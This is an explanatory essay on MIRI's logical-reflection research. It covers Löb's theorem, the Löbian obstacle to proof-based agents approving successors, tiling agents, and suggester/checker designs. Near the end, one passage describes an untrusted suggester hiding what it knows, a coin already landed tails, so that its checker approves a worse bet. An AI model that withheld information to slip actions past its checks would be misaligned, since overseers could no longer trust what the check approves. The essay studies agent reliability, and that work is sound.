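# Logical reflection in MIRI's agent-foundations research: Löb's theorem, the Löbian obstacle and the tiling problem

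## What was the logical reflection programme trying to achieve?

In about 2011, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, known until 2013 as the Singularity Institute, began studying AI systems that change themselves. Suppose an agent, meaning any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, can rewrite its own program or build a second agent to take over its work. Before doing either, it needs reason to believe that the result will pursue the same goal competently. MIRI's researchers asked how an agent that reasons by mathematical proof could justify that belief. They found that Löb's theorem, a result in logic, was an obstacle, and they spent several years looking for ways around it.

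The first agent is the parent and the resulting agent is the successor, even when the successor is only the parent's own next version. The parent cannot settle the matter by predicting everything the successor will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, explains why in *Vingean reflection*, an article in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers decided to run it without knowing which moves it would make or how Kasparov would answer them. Anyone who could predict its moves exactly could play as well as it did, as the companion article *Vingean uncertainty* notes. But the programmers understood how Deep Blue searched through possible moves and replies, so they could justifiably conclude that it would be trying to win.

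The companion article quotes the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that his extrapolations of technology broke down once they reached intelligences greater than our own. The resulting Vingean principle is that a parent must be able to trust a successor without predicting its particular actions. The principle also applies to smaller decisions than building a new machine. Chess players deciding whether to think for another minute do not know what their extra thoughts will be, but they would not bother if they expected those thoughts to be aimed at losing.

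In formal work, the principle limits what the parent has to prove. The parent may prove that every action the successor takes will serve the goal, but it should not need to prove which actions the successor will take or in what order. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), MIRI researchers Fallenstein and Soares argue that theoretical models ought to respect this limit, and that expected utility maximisation, the usual model of a rational agent, does not. In that model, the agent scores each possible outcome, weights the scores by probability, and picks the option with the highest average. An ideal maximiser works out all the consequences of each option, including every move a successor would make. A proof can cover all the successor's actions without working out each one, just as one can prove that every even square is divisible by four without listing the even squares.

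### Why proof, and what a proof would have to cover

In the June 2013 post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky gave another reason for starting with proof. A self-improving agent might rewrite itself many times, and he wanted the total chance of catastrophe not to grow with each rewrite. If every rewrite carried an independent one per cent chance of disaster, an agent would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred rewrites and almost no chance of surviving a thousand. Testing a new version on sample problems and looking at its average score leaves an independent risk of this kind, so Yudkowsky thought such testing unsuitable for changes that could damage the agent's goals. A correct proof from true axioms adds no new risk at each rewrite.

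The remaining risk is that the axioms misdescribe the hardware or the goal, in which case all the proofs that rely on them can go wrong together. Yudkowsky argued that the axioms could be true because early self-modification would happen inside a computer chip, which is far more predictable than the world outside it. He limited this claim to certain kinds of self-modification at some stages of an AI's development.

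*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) had already described a machine that works this way. Its program has two parts. One deals with the outside world and might be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, which assigns a number to how well things go and takes into account the resources used in computing. The proof searcher produces candidate rewrites of the program together with attempted proofs, until it proves that making a certain rewrite immediately gives higher utility than leaving the program alone. The machine carries out the rewrite only after finding this proof. The rewrite may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

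Leaving the program alone includes letting it continue to search for something better. A rewrite that passes the test is therefore better than the alternatives the machine might have found by waiting, and Schmidhuber concluded that such a rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the machine's resources and its initial way of searching. He acknowledged that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it lacks time and memory. This did not worry him much, since without a proof "humans cannot do much either". More recently, Nada Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026) proposes that programs able to modify themselves should have to attach proofs to their modifications.

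MIRI's question arises when the rewrite replaces the proof searcher. The parent would ideally reason that the new searcher will act only on what it has proved, and that whatever it proves is true, so its actions will be good. This argument respects the Vingean principle because it doesn't mention any particular action. But the parent then has to prove that whatever the new searcher proves is true. If the new searcher uses the parent's axioms and rules, the parent has to prove that whatever can be proved from its own axioms and rules is true.

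### What a theory can express about its own proofs

A theory, or proof system, is a set of axioms and rules for deriving statements mechanically. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it line by line. The standard example of a theory is Peano arithmetic (PA), a set of axioms for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The axioms describe how addition and multiplication behave and include induction, the principle that if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every whole number.

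PA's statements are only about numbers, but the logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how numbers can stand for statements and proofs. Suppose each symbol has a code, say 1 for "0" and 2 for "=". The statement "0 = 0" then becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1. Using these codes as powers of successive primes turns the sequence into a single number, 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factorising 90 gives the sequence back. A proof is a list of statements, so it can also be turned into a single, enormous number. Checking whether a number codes a proof of a given statement is then a calculation with whole numbers, which PA can describe.

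For any statement φ, the claim "some number codes a proof of φ" is a statement of arithmetic, which logicians write □φ and read "box φ". They can also code computer programs as numbers, so arithmetic is useful as a toy model of self-modification. The claim "the successor will find a proof that this action is safe" can be written as a statement about numbers, and the parent can try to prove things about it.

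If PA proves φ, then it also proves □φ, because the proof has a definite code number and PA can verify that this number codes a proof of φ. Going from □φ to φ is harder, because □φ asserts only that such a number exists, and from inside PA it is not obvious that φ follows.

A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, since 0 = 1 is false, but a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. The parent needs to establish soundness, because consistency doesn't guarantee that its successor's conclusions are true. PA has no formula that means "true", so within PA soundness can only be expressed as a collection of statements of the form "if □φ, then φ", one for every φ, called the soundness schema.

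Consistency is easier to express, as the single statement that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory that contains PA and has axioms a machine can list does not prove its own consistency. A stronger theory may prove it. For example, PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" proves PA's consistency in one line, but cannot prove its own.

Suppose we add the opposite axiom, "PA is inconsistent", to PA. If PA is consistent, this axiom is false, but Gödel's theorem shows that PA cannot refute it, so the new theory is also consistent. Now suppose a program searches through all the numbers for a PA proof of 0 = 1 and stops when it finds one. An agent that relied on the new theory would prove that the program eventually stops, and might wait for it forever without deriving a contradiction that revealed the mistake.

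An agent that trusts its own theory would seem to need the soundness schema. Consistency is one case of that schema, so Gödel's theorem already rules out proving all of it. Löb's theorem, a later and stronger result, limits much more tightly which parts a theory can prove. As Yudkowsky explained in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), this means, roughly, that a mathematical system can prove the soundness only of weaker systems. If an AI built its successors in the most obvious way, each would have to use a weaker proof system than the one before. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

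### From the 2011 challenge to the 2015 agenda

Yudkowsky raised the problem in 2011, and it soon appeared in *So You Want to Save the World*, an early list of open problems in AI safety. According to the list, he argued that existing decision theories, the formal accounts of rational choice, run into problems with Löb's theorem when an agent considers radically changing how it makes decisions, and that a new, "reflectively consistent" theory was needed. The list also includes a more hopeful summary by Daniel Dewey, who took the reliability of formal proof as a sign that long chains of self-improvement are possible. MIRI's programme was in effect an attempt to find out whether Dewey's inference was sound despite Yudkowsky's objection.

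The first workshop on the subject ran from 11 to 18 November 2012 and had four participants (MIRI 2013): Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. Christiano brought an idea for a system that could hold probabilities about its own probabilities. Yudkowsky recalled that the group spent the week proving that successive versions would fail, and got something promising a day after they were due to finish. He added that the obstacle was still unresolved. They had shown that a suitable assignment of probabilities should exist, but not how to compute it or how a self-modifying agent would use it. A second workshop was planned for 3 to 24 April 2013, with eight more people, including Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Patrick LaVictoire, due to join for the first nine days.

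Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling paper, which drew on both meetings, appeared in draft that June. Its title compares a series of agents, each building a similar successor, to tiles repeating across a floor. A property tiles if agents that have it approve only successors or modifications that keep it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were chiefly concerned with whether an agent's goal, and the way of deciding that goes with it, would tile. They set out the Löbian obstacle formally and found technical ways of avoiding it, though by their own description these left the underlying puzzles "only partially addressed".

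In July 2013 MIRI announced another workshop for that December, with the Löbian obstacle among its topics, and the series reached its ninth meeting in November 2016, according to MIRI's *Research Workshops* page. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* was the fourth of six reports explaining MIRI's research agenda. Their overview of that agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, placed Vingean reflection under "highly reliable agent designs", beside decision theory, logical uncertainty and realistic models of the world. MIRI later changed direction, but work on tiling continued. *Understanding Trust*, by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), studies tiling for agents that maximise expected utility and need not prove that their actions meet some standard.

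### What would have counted as success

At minimum, success would have required a fully specified agent and a proof that it would approve a successor whose reasoning was as strong as its own, that its goal would survive any number of successions, and that no agent in the chain would need to foresee its successor's actions. The tiling paper achieved part of this for agents that use logic to reason about a deterministic world, even when they know that world only partially.

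Two problems that Yudkowsky considered deeper than the Löbian obstacle remained open. The first arises when agents reason with probabilities. New evidence can lower a probability but cannot undo a proof, so an approval based on probabilities may not last. The second concerns agents with limited computing power. They cannot find the best possible option, and a rule of accepting anything good enough is too weak. Schmidhuber's rule is to switch when switching is provably better, which the paper describes as underspecified.

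This work did not offer a design for a real AI. Yudkowsky wrote that the paper's content was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", and that first-order logic, which its proofs use, is a poor fit for most environments outside a computer chip. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defended the model as the best then available for abstract reasoning about a successor. The work's supporters also did not present Löb's theorem as a barrier to building AI. One of them, commenting under Yudkowsky's post, granted that whoever built a safe AI might solve the problem as a side effect of other work, and that it was "neither obvious nor certain" that working on the problem directly would bring such an AI closer.

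Yudkowsky justified doing the work anyway by comparing it to chess. Someone who cannot describe how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is confused about the rules or the structure of the computation, and has no hope of designing a player that works within real limits, though such a description would still be far from enough to build Deep Blue. He thought that stable self-modification, where even the unlimited case was unsolved, might be in the same position, but he conceded that nobody could be certain the comparison held.

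## Why can a consistent proof system not vouch for all its own proofs?

Löb's theorem is about statements of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". With an arrow for "if … then", the theorem for Peano arithmetic is:

If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

The same holds for any theory that contains PA and has axioms a machine can list. PA can therefore prove "if PA proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ, so the assurance adds nothing.

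Yudkowsky's *(The Cartoon Guide to) Löb's Theorem* uses the example "1 + 2 = 5". If PA is consistent, it has no proof of this, so "if PA proves that 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5" is true because its first half is false. Yet PA cannot prove even this seemingly modest claim about its own proofs, since by Löb's theorem it would then also prove that 1 + 2 = 5. The theorem applies equally to more plausible statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Anyone who showed within PA that a PA proof of the conjecture would be correct could turn that argument into a proof of the conjecture.

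This is odd because PA can check any particular proof. For example, it can calculate whether the number 1,000 codes a proof of φ. If it does, φ is a theorem of PA. If it doesn't, PA proves that it doesn't. In both cases, PA proves "if 1,000 codes a proof of φ, then φ", and the same goes for every other number. But unless PA already proves φ, it cannot prove the single statement "for every number n, if n codes a proof of φ, then φ".

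Yudkowsky says we trust PA because everything it has proved so far has turned out to be true, and we generalise from that record as a scientist would. Such generalisations sometimes fail, so a proof from PA itself would be more reassuring. The post that introduced the cartoon guide mentions in brackets that being unable to trust a proof system just like one's own "may be an issue for self-modifying AIs".

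### Henkin's question and the three conditions

The theorem began as the answer to a question about a single sentence. Gödel had constructed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability and shown that PA, if consistent, does not prove it. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability. Martin Löb's *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb 1955) shows that it does. Since H is equivalent to □H, PA proves □H → H, and the theorem then implies that PA proves H. An earlier version of the paper dealt only with Henkin's sentence, and the journal's referee suggested the general form.

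The proof needs to know very little about □. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives three conditions, which simplify a more complicated set that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays introduced in 1939:

1. If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
2. PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. PA proves □φ → □□φ.

The first condition holds because PA can check any actual proof. The second holds because a proof of "if φ, then ψ" followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of ψ once ψ is added as the last line, and PA can verify that this always works. The third condition is the first one carried out inside PA. For any φ, PA can prove that if φ has a proof, then there is also a proof that φ has a proof.

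The first condition applies only once PA has proved φ. It is easily confused with the claim that PA proves φ → □φ, which means that if φ is true, it is provable. Gödel's sentence is a counterexample to that formula.

### The proof

Löb's argument uses a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". Arithmetic has no word for "this sentence", so L has to refer to itself indirectly. The construction starts with a formula containing a blank: "if filling the blank in formula number __ with that same number gives a provable sentence, then φ". If this formula has code number f, then writing f in the blank gives a sentence about the result of filling the blank in formula f with f, and that result is the sentence itself. Yudkowsky compares L to a recipe that, when followed, produces a copy of the whole sentence, recipe included.

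One can construct L for any φ, but constructing L does not prove L. Now suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. Then each line below is a theorem of PA, where ↔ means "if and only if".

1. **L ↔ (□L → φ).** This is how we built L.
2. **□(L → (□L → φ)).** PA has proved the left-to-right half of line 1, so by the first condition it proves that this half is provable.
3. **□L → □(□L → φ).** The second condition lets us distribute the box over the outer arrow.
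4. **□L → (□□L → □φ).** The second condition does the same for the inner arrow.
5. **□L → □□L.** This is the third condition applied to L.
6. **□L → □φ.** Line 4 needs both □L and □□L, and line 5 supplies the second from the first.
7. **□φ → φ.** This is the assumption.
8. **□L → φ.** Chain lines 6 and 7 together.
9. **L.** Line 8 is the right-hand side of line 1, so L follows.
10. **□L.** PA has just proved L, so the first condition applies.
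11. **φ.** Combine lines 8 and 10.

The first six lines hold for every φ and show that a proof of L could be converted into a proof of φ. The assumption is used only at line 7, to get from "φ is provable" to φ. This lets PA prove L, and φ then follows.

### Why the Santa Claus argument fails and Löb's does not

The Open Logic Project's free logic textbook introduces the theorem with a trick proof that Santa Claus exists. Let X be the sentence "if X is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose X is true. Then, as X states, if X is true, Santa Claus exists. We are supposing that X is true, so Santa Claus exists. We have shown that if X is true, then Santa Claus exists. But that is X itself, so X is true, and Santa Claus exists.

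Löb ended his paper with a general version of this paradox, again at the referee's suggestion. He pointed out that it never uses the word "not", so it can serve as a test for inconsistency even in formal systems without a symbol for negation. The American logician Haskell Curry had published a related paradox in 1942.

In a 2021 essay in the journal *Inference*, Graham Priest finds the same structure in Curry's paradox and Löb's proof. They differ in the step from "X is true" to X, which we take for granted with every sentence. If we replace "provable" with "true" throughout Löb's derivation, line 7 holds automatically for any φ instead of being an assumption, and the argument proves everything. This is one way to see why PA has no formula that means "true". If it had one, it would prove that 1 + 2 = 5. PA does have a formula for "provable", but line 7 isn't automatic for that formula, and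 the derivation shows that PA can prove line 7 only for statements it can prove anyway.

Priest objects to this standard diagnosis. He points out that every instance of "if φ is provable, then φ" is true, and thinks that good axioms for arithmetic should prove them. He would rather give up the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A, then B", and work in an arithmetic that contains some contradictions.

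### Consistency, and the whole soundness schema

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, the statement □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to PA being consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves this statement, it also proves 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency.

Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's, by a shorter argument that some people find easier to believe. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and add "not φ" to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that PA has no proof of φ. But if PA has no proof of φ, adding "not φ" to it cannot cause a contradiction. The enlarged theory can prove this implication too, so it proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore contradicts "not φ", which means that PA proves φ.

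The soundness schema covers false statements too, so a theory that proved every instance of its own schema would prove every statement in its language, including 0 = 1. Adding the schema as axioms does not help if □ also covers proofs that use those axioms, because Löb's argument applies to the new theory too. If PA's proofs are sound, one can safely add axioms stating that they are, but those axioms do not cover the proofs of the resulting stronger theory.

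Logicians have a nearly complete answer to whether some cleverer principle of self-trust could work, for principles written using only □ and the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if". They use a system called GL, for Gödel and Löb, which adds the first two provability conditions and Löb's theorem, in the form □(□φ → φ) → □φ, to ordinary propositional logic. The third condition follows from these. (Timothy Smiley was the first to write Löb's theorem as a principle of this kind, in a 1963 paper on the logical basis of ethics.) In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL contains exactly those principles that PA can prove no matter which arithmetical statements replace the letters. A computer can decide whether any given formula is one of them.

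GL does not include the formula □φ → φ, and adding it produces a contradiction. Moving to a stronger theory does not help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dick de Jongh and others showed in 1991 that GL is also the right logic for any theory that has a modest amount of induction, can handle powers of two, and proves no false statements of a certain simple kind. The entry contrasts GL with the logic of knowledge, where "if one knows φ, then φ is true" is normally among the most important principles. An agent whose beliefs are the theorems of a fixed theory has no such principle for its own beliefs.

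### Proving each case without proving them all

PA proves that, for every n, it has a proof of the statement "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". If n does not code such a proof, a calculation shows this. If n does, then PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including this statement. Yet PA cannot prove that no n codes a proof of 0 = 1, because that would be proving its own consistency.

This example is artificial, but the same gap appears in a theorem about ordinary whole numbers that the English mathematician Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944. Choose a starting number and write it in base 2, as a sum of powers of two, with the exponents in base 2 as well. Replace every 2 that stands for the base with a 3, and subtract one. Write the result in base 3 in the same way, change the base to 4, subtract one, and carry on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it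 begins like this:

| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The numbers grow for an extremely long time, but Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches zero. The last column shows why. Its entries are ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity, and ω is the first ordinal after all the finite numbers. Changing the base makes the number bigger but leaves the ordinal unchanged, and subtracting one then makes the ordinal smaller. A sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the process must stop. Starting from 4, the number of steps has more than 120 million digits.

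Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA cannot prove that all these sequences end. In *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, Rathjen (2014) gives a more elementary proof and argues that Goodstein nearly reached the result himself. Goodstein claimed unprovability in the original version of his paper, but removed the claim after Bernays, who refereed it, pointed out that the statement as Goodstein had framed it could not be expressed in PA.

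PA can nevertheless deal with each starting number separately. For 3, the proof is the six-term calculation above. For 4, the sequence is far too long to write out, but PA can prove by induction that it ends. Larger starting numbers have taller towers of exponents and need more complicated inductions, but there is a recipe that produces the proof for any given number, and PA can verify that the recipe always works. So PA proves "for every n, PA proves that the sequence from n ends", but it does not prove "for every n, the sequence from n ends". The inductions get more complicated without limit, and no single PA proof covers them all.

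The missing step is a small piece of soundness: for every n, if PA proves that the sequence from n ends, then it does end. In a wider family of Goodstein sequences, the base may rise by any primitive recursive rule, roughly one that a program can compute using only loops whose length is fixed before they start. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) includes the theorem that, over PA, "all of these sequences end" is equivalent to the 1-consistency of PA, which is a form of soundness. 1-consistency means that PA never proves that a number with some mechanically checkable property exists when there is no such number.

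A person who followed this reasoning would probably take the last step. In *Predicativity beyond Γ₀*, Nik Weaver (2007) criticized theories of reasoning that forbid it. Leading logicians had held that a predicativist, who believes sets have to be built up from below, could accept each of an infinite series of statements about ordinals, but never the statement that they all hold. Weaver imagines a rational actor who can see that he would accept a proof of each statement in a set, but cannot accept all the statements. Weaver finds it "difficult to imagine a plausible set of beliefs" that would prevent this. His objection is strongest when the move from each statement to the next is essentially the same, since someone who understands induction should then be able to infer them all. He allows for exceptions, such as a reasoner who doesn't regard infinite sets as legitimate.

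With Goodstein sequences, PA is in the position that Weaver found implausible for a person, though he was not writing about PA. This does not refute him. A reasoner who takes the step is using a principle that PA lacks, so PA was never a full description of how that person reasons. Adding the principle to PA gives a stronger theory, and the same objection applies to that theory. Weaver's objection works well against anyone who claims to have written down everything a rational person would accept. The designer of a proof-based agent is in a different position, because the agent can take only the steps that its axioms and rules allow, however reasonable another step looks from outside.

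### Does it help to limit the length of proofs?

□φ allows a proof of any length, but a real machine only deals with proofs of limited length. With a fixed limit, the trouble goes away. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters". There are only finitely many texts of that length, so PA can check them all. If one of them is a proof of φ, then PA proves φ. If none is, PA proves that □ₖφ is false. Either way, PA proves □ₖφ → φ, and this holds for every φ, including "1 + 2 = 5".

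But this proof works by checking every text of up to k characters, so it is vastly longer than k, and a higher limit needs a new proof. An agent would want a single proof that covered every case it might meet, with longer proofs allowed for bigger problems. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed that Löb's theorem then applies again. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be the greatest length allowed for a proof of p(k). Suppose PA proves, for all k at once, that p(k) holds if it has a proof no longer than f(k). Then PA proves that p(k) holds for every k above some threshold.

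The theorem requires the limit f(k) to grow fast enough. Writing down the number k takes about log k characters, so a limit that grew no faster than this would leave very little room for a proof. Critch also allows for the extra length needed for one proof to describe another. For a practical theorem prover, he expects this to multiply the length by at most a constant, in which case any limit that grows faster than log k is enough.

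His proof follows Löb's, but uses a separate sentence L(k) for each k and counts characters. Joining two proofs gives a proof as long as both together plus a constant, and a proof that another proof exists is longer than the original by the factor just mentioned. Critch picks intermediate limits between log k and f(k) so that all these proofs fit once k is large enough. The length limit doesn't block the step from L to □L (line 10 in the original derivation), where we might have expected it to, because PA has a single proof of fixed length that covers L(k) for every k beyond a certain point. To prove a particular L(k), we only have to fill in k, which adds roughly log k characters.

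Critch wanted the theorem because it implies that two programs will cooperate if each is built to cooperate on finding a proof that the other cooperates, and both search far enough. The theorem is discouraging for an agent that wants to trust its own proofs. If p(k) is false for even one k beyond the threshold, a theory that proves the general statement of trust also proves something false. The agent could stick to values of k below some ceiling and check them case by case, but it would then have a fixed limit again, and its proofs about its proofs would be far longer than the proofs themselves.

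## How does this stop a proof-based agent from approving a successor?

In their tiling paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff study an agent with a goal that any outcome either meets or fails to meet. The agent lives in a deterministic world that it can describe completely in a theory T containing PA. It carries out an action only after proving in T that the action will lead either to the goal or to the default, the harmless outcome of doing nothing.

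Building another agent is one of the available actions, so the rule applies to it too. Many formal models are less strict about an agent's own future. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, assumes that its later versions will keep maximising expected utility. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) instead treats the agent as part of the physical world, so the agent has to convince itself that a later version will behave well, as it would with any other machine. Even leaving its own code unchanged counts as choosing an identical successor.

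### The two registers

In one example of the rule, an agent can write a number in each of two registers, which are small slots of computer memory. It earns $20 if the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12, gets $0 if it leaves the registers blank, and loses $1,000 if it writes any other pair. The goal is to earn the $20, and leaving the registers blank is the default.

An agent working alone can prove that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, conclude that this pair pays $20, and write 2 and 6.

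Now suppose the agent does not solve the problem itself but considers building a successor to do it, with the same goal, the same theory and the same rule for acting. The parent can read the successor's program. It would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will write a pair of numbers only after finding a proof in T that this pair pays $20.
2. If it finds no such proof, it will leave the registers blank, and the payoff will be $0.
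3. If T proves that a pair pays $20, then that pair does pay $20.
4. So whatever the successor does, the payoff will be $20 or $0.

The parent needs line 4 before it may build the successor. It can prove lines 1 and 2 by examining the program. The argument respects the Vingean principle because it covers every pair at once and doesn't predict which one the successor will write.

Line 3 is an instance of the soundness schema, so by Löb's theorem T can prove it for a given pair only if T already proves that the pair pays $20. T does prove this for 2 and 6. But 3 and 5 add up to 8 and multiply to 15, so writing them costs $1,000. If T proved line 3 for this pair, it would also prove that the pair pays $20. Since T also proves that 3 times 5 is 15, it would be inconsistent.

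The parent knows that 3 × 5 is 15, and that its successor will write 3 and 5 only after finding a proof in T that they pay $20. But the parent cannot prove that no such proof exists, because that would amount to proving T consistent. It therefore cannot rule out that the successor will lose $1,000, so it doesn't build the successor. Yet the parent itself would write any pair for which it found a proof in T that the pair pays $20.

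In a problem this simple, the parent could avoid the obstacle by building a successor that adds and multiplies its two numbers and writes them only if their sum is 8 and their product is 12. T proves that the ordinary procedures for adding and multiplying work for all numbers, so the parent could approve this design without reasoning about proofs. The obstacle matters when an agent can't use such a calculation to check whether an action is good, for example because the action's effects go on indefinitely or because the action is to build another agent.

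### If the parent could see the proof coming

Line 3 is also harmless if the parent knows which proof the successor will find, since T, like PA, can establish the conclusion of any single proof it can check. A parent that could trace the successor's whole search would see it prove that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, and could check both equations. It would need only this one case of line 3, which Löb's theorem does not rule out.

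But by then the parent already has the proof and could write 2 and 6 itself, without building anything. The successor might still be useful if, say, it could reach registers that the parent couldn't, but it could not help by reasoning better, since the parent would have had to do all of the successor's reasoning first. A parent usually wants a successor because the successor will find proofs that the parent has not found, and for those the parent needs line 3 in general.

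### An untrusted suggester and a trusted checker

Line 1 seems to require the parent to understand how the successor searches for proofs, and that search may be the most complicated part of the machine. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoid this by splitting the agent into a suggester and a checker. The suggester proposes actions, each with an attempted proof that the action is good. The checker goes through the proof line by line, and the agent carries out the action only if every step is valid.

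The parent then needs to understand only the checker, which can be a short program. The suggester can be a learning algorithm that nobody understands, even an adversarial one. It cannot get a bad action past the checker unless T proves something false. The worst it can do is fail to supply a good proof, in which case the agent does nothing.

Fallenstein and Soares use a version of this design in which the agent also has a fallback policy, a simple rule that gives a default action for each thing the agent might observe. When the agent observes o, the suggester may propose an action a, together with a proof in T that

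EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)),

where f(o) is the fallback action and EU stands for expected utility. If the proof is valid, the agent does a. Otherwise it does f(o). They connect this to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's aim of building an AI that is probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive. The fallback can be "do nothing", which is unlikely to destroy the world, and the checker makes sure that the agent does at least as well as that. The suggester's job is to make the agent beneficial.

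This design can handle uncertainty about the world, since the inequality compares averages over what might happen, but it runs into the same obstacle. To replace itself with a new agent of the same kind, the old agent has to prove two things. The first is that the new fallback policy would do at least as well as the old one, which is a question about the world. The second is that, whatever the new agent observes, its action will be at least as good as its own fallback. A human designer would say that the second is obvious, because the new agent either uses its fallback or takes another action after its checker has approved a proof that the action is at least as good. But this assumes that what the checker approves is true. If T could prove that about itself, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the fallback, whatever the agent observes, which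 would make the fallback "the worst of all possible policies".

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine fares slightly worse. Fallenstein and Soares describe it as a suggester and checker whose fallback is to carry on as the same machine. Like the other agents, it cannot approve a rewrite that uses the same theory. It could avoid this problem by moving only to weaker theories, which Fallenstein and Soares thought undesirable. But it also has to prove that a rewrite would be better than carrying on, and it can't, because it can't prove its own theory consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the checker might later accept a proof of anything, and the suggester might by luck propose the best possible action. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

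A checker also rejects improvements for which the suggester has no proof. This limitation is separate from the Löbian obstacle. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no checking procedure that always gives an answer can accept every improvement to a program and reject every other change.

The split between suggester and checker depends on the fact that no further information can make a valid proof invalid, so a suggester gains nothing by hiding facts from the checker. A comment under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* points out that new information can change probabilities. Suppose an agent accepts any bet worth at least $20 on average, and someone offers it $50 if a coin lands heads and $10 if it lands tails. The checker calculates that the bet is worth $30 with a fair coin and approves it. If the suggester has already seen the coin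 land tails and doesn't mention it, the checker still approves the bet, because its arithmetic is correct, and the agent gets only $10.

### Could the parent use a stronger theory?

A parent can prove line 3 if its own theory is stronger than its successor's. Let T+1 be T together with axioms stating, for each formula φ and every number n, that if T proves φ(n), then φ(n) is true. A parent that uses T+1 can approve a successor that uses T. Similarly, T+2 adds axioms about what T+1 proves, and a parent that uses T+2 can approve a successor that uses T+1.

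Fallenstein and Soares take ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, as the bottom level and consider an agent that starts seven levels up. It can rewrite itself seven times before it is using plain ZFC, and this argument will not justify another rewrite. Accepting the higher levels also requires believing more. Fallenstein and Soares show that all the levels are consistent by assuming that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a kind of infinity so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists. Mathematicians usually make the same assumption to show that ZFC itself is consistent.

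Ordinals can extend the levels past the finite numbers. T+ω contains all the axioms of T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on. A parent that uses T+ω can approve a successor at T+1,000 or T+1,000,000, but it has to name the level in advance, because a successor that could use any finite level would in effect be using T+ω. A parent that starts at T+(ω+1) can put off this choice by one generation by building a successor at T+ω, which then has to name a number when it builds its own successor.

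Each successor has a smaller ordinal than its parent and, as with Goodstein's sequences, the decrease has to end. Starting from a bigger ordinal can postpone the end, but no starting ordinal allows a parent to approve an endless line of successors.

A successor one level down also cannot prove some theorems that its parent can. If T is PA, for example, T+1 proves that all Goodstein sequences end and T does not. A successor at the bottom level could therefore fail to approve an action that its parent could have proved safe. This loss might never matter in practice, but it is strange that a self-improving agent must give up theorems to improve.

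### "Start with a very large number"

One reply is that no real agent needs an endless line of successors. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable grantmaker, asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess three MIRI papers. One reviewer thought there were easier ways around the obstacle than those MIRI usually pursued, and wrote that repeatedly adding axioms of this kind should produce agents that build agents "up to any finite depth".

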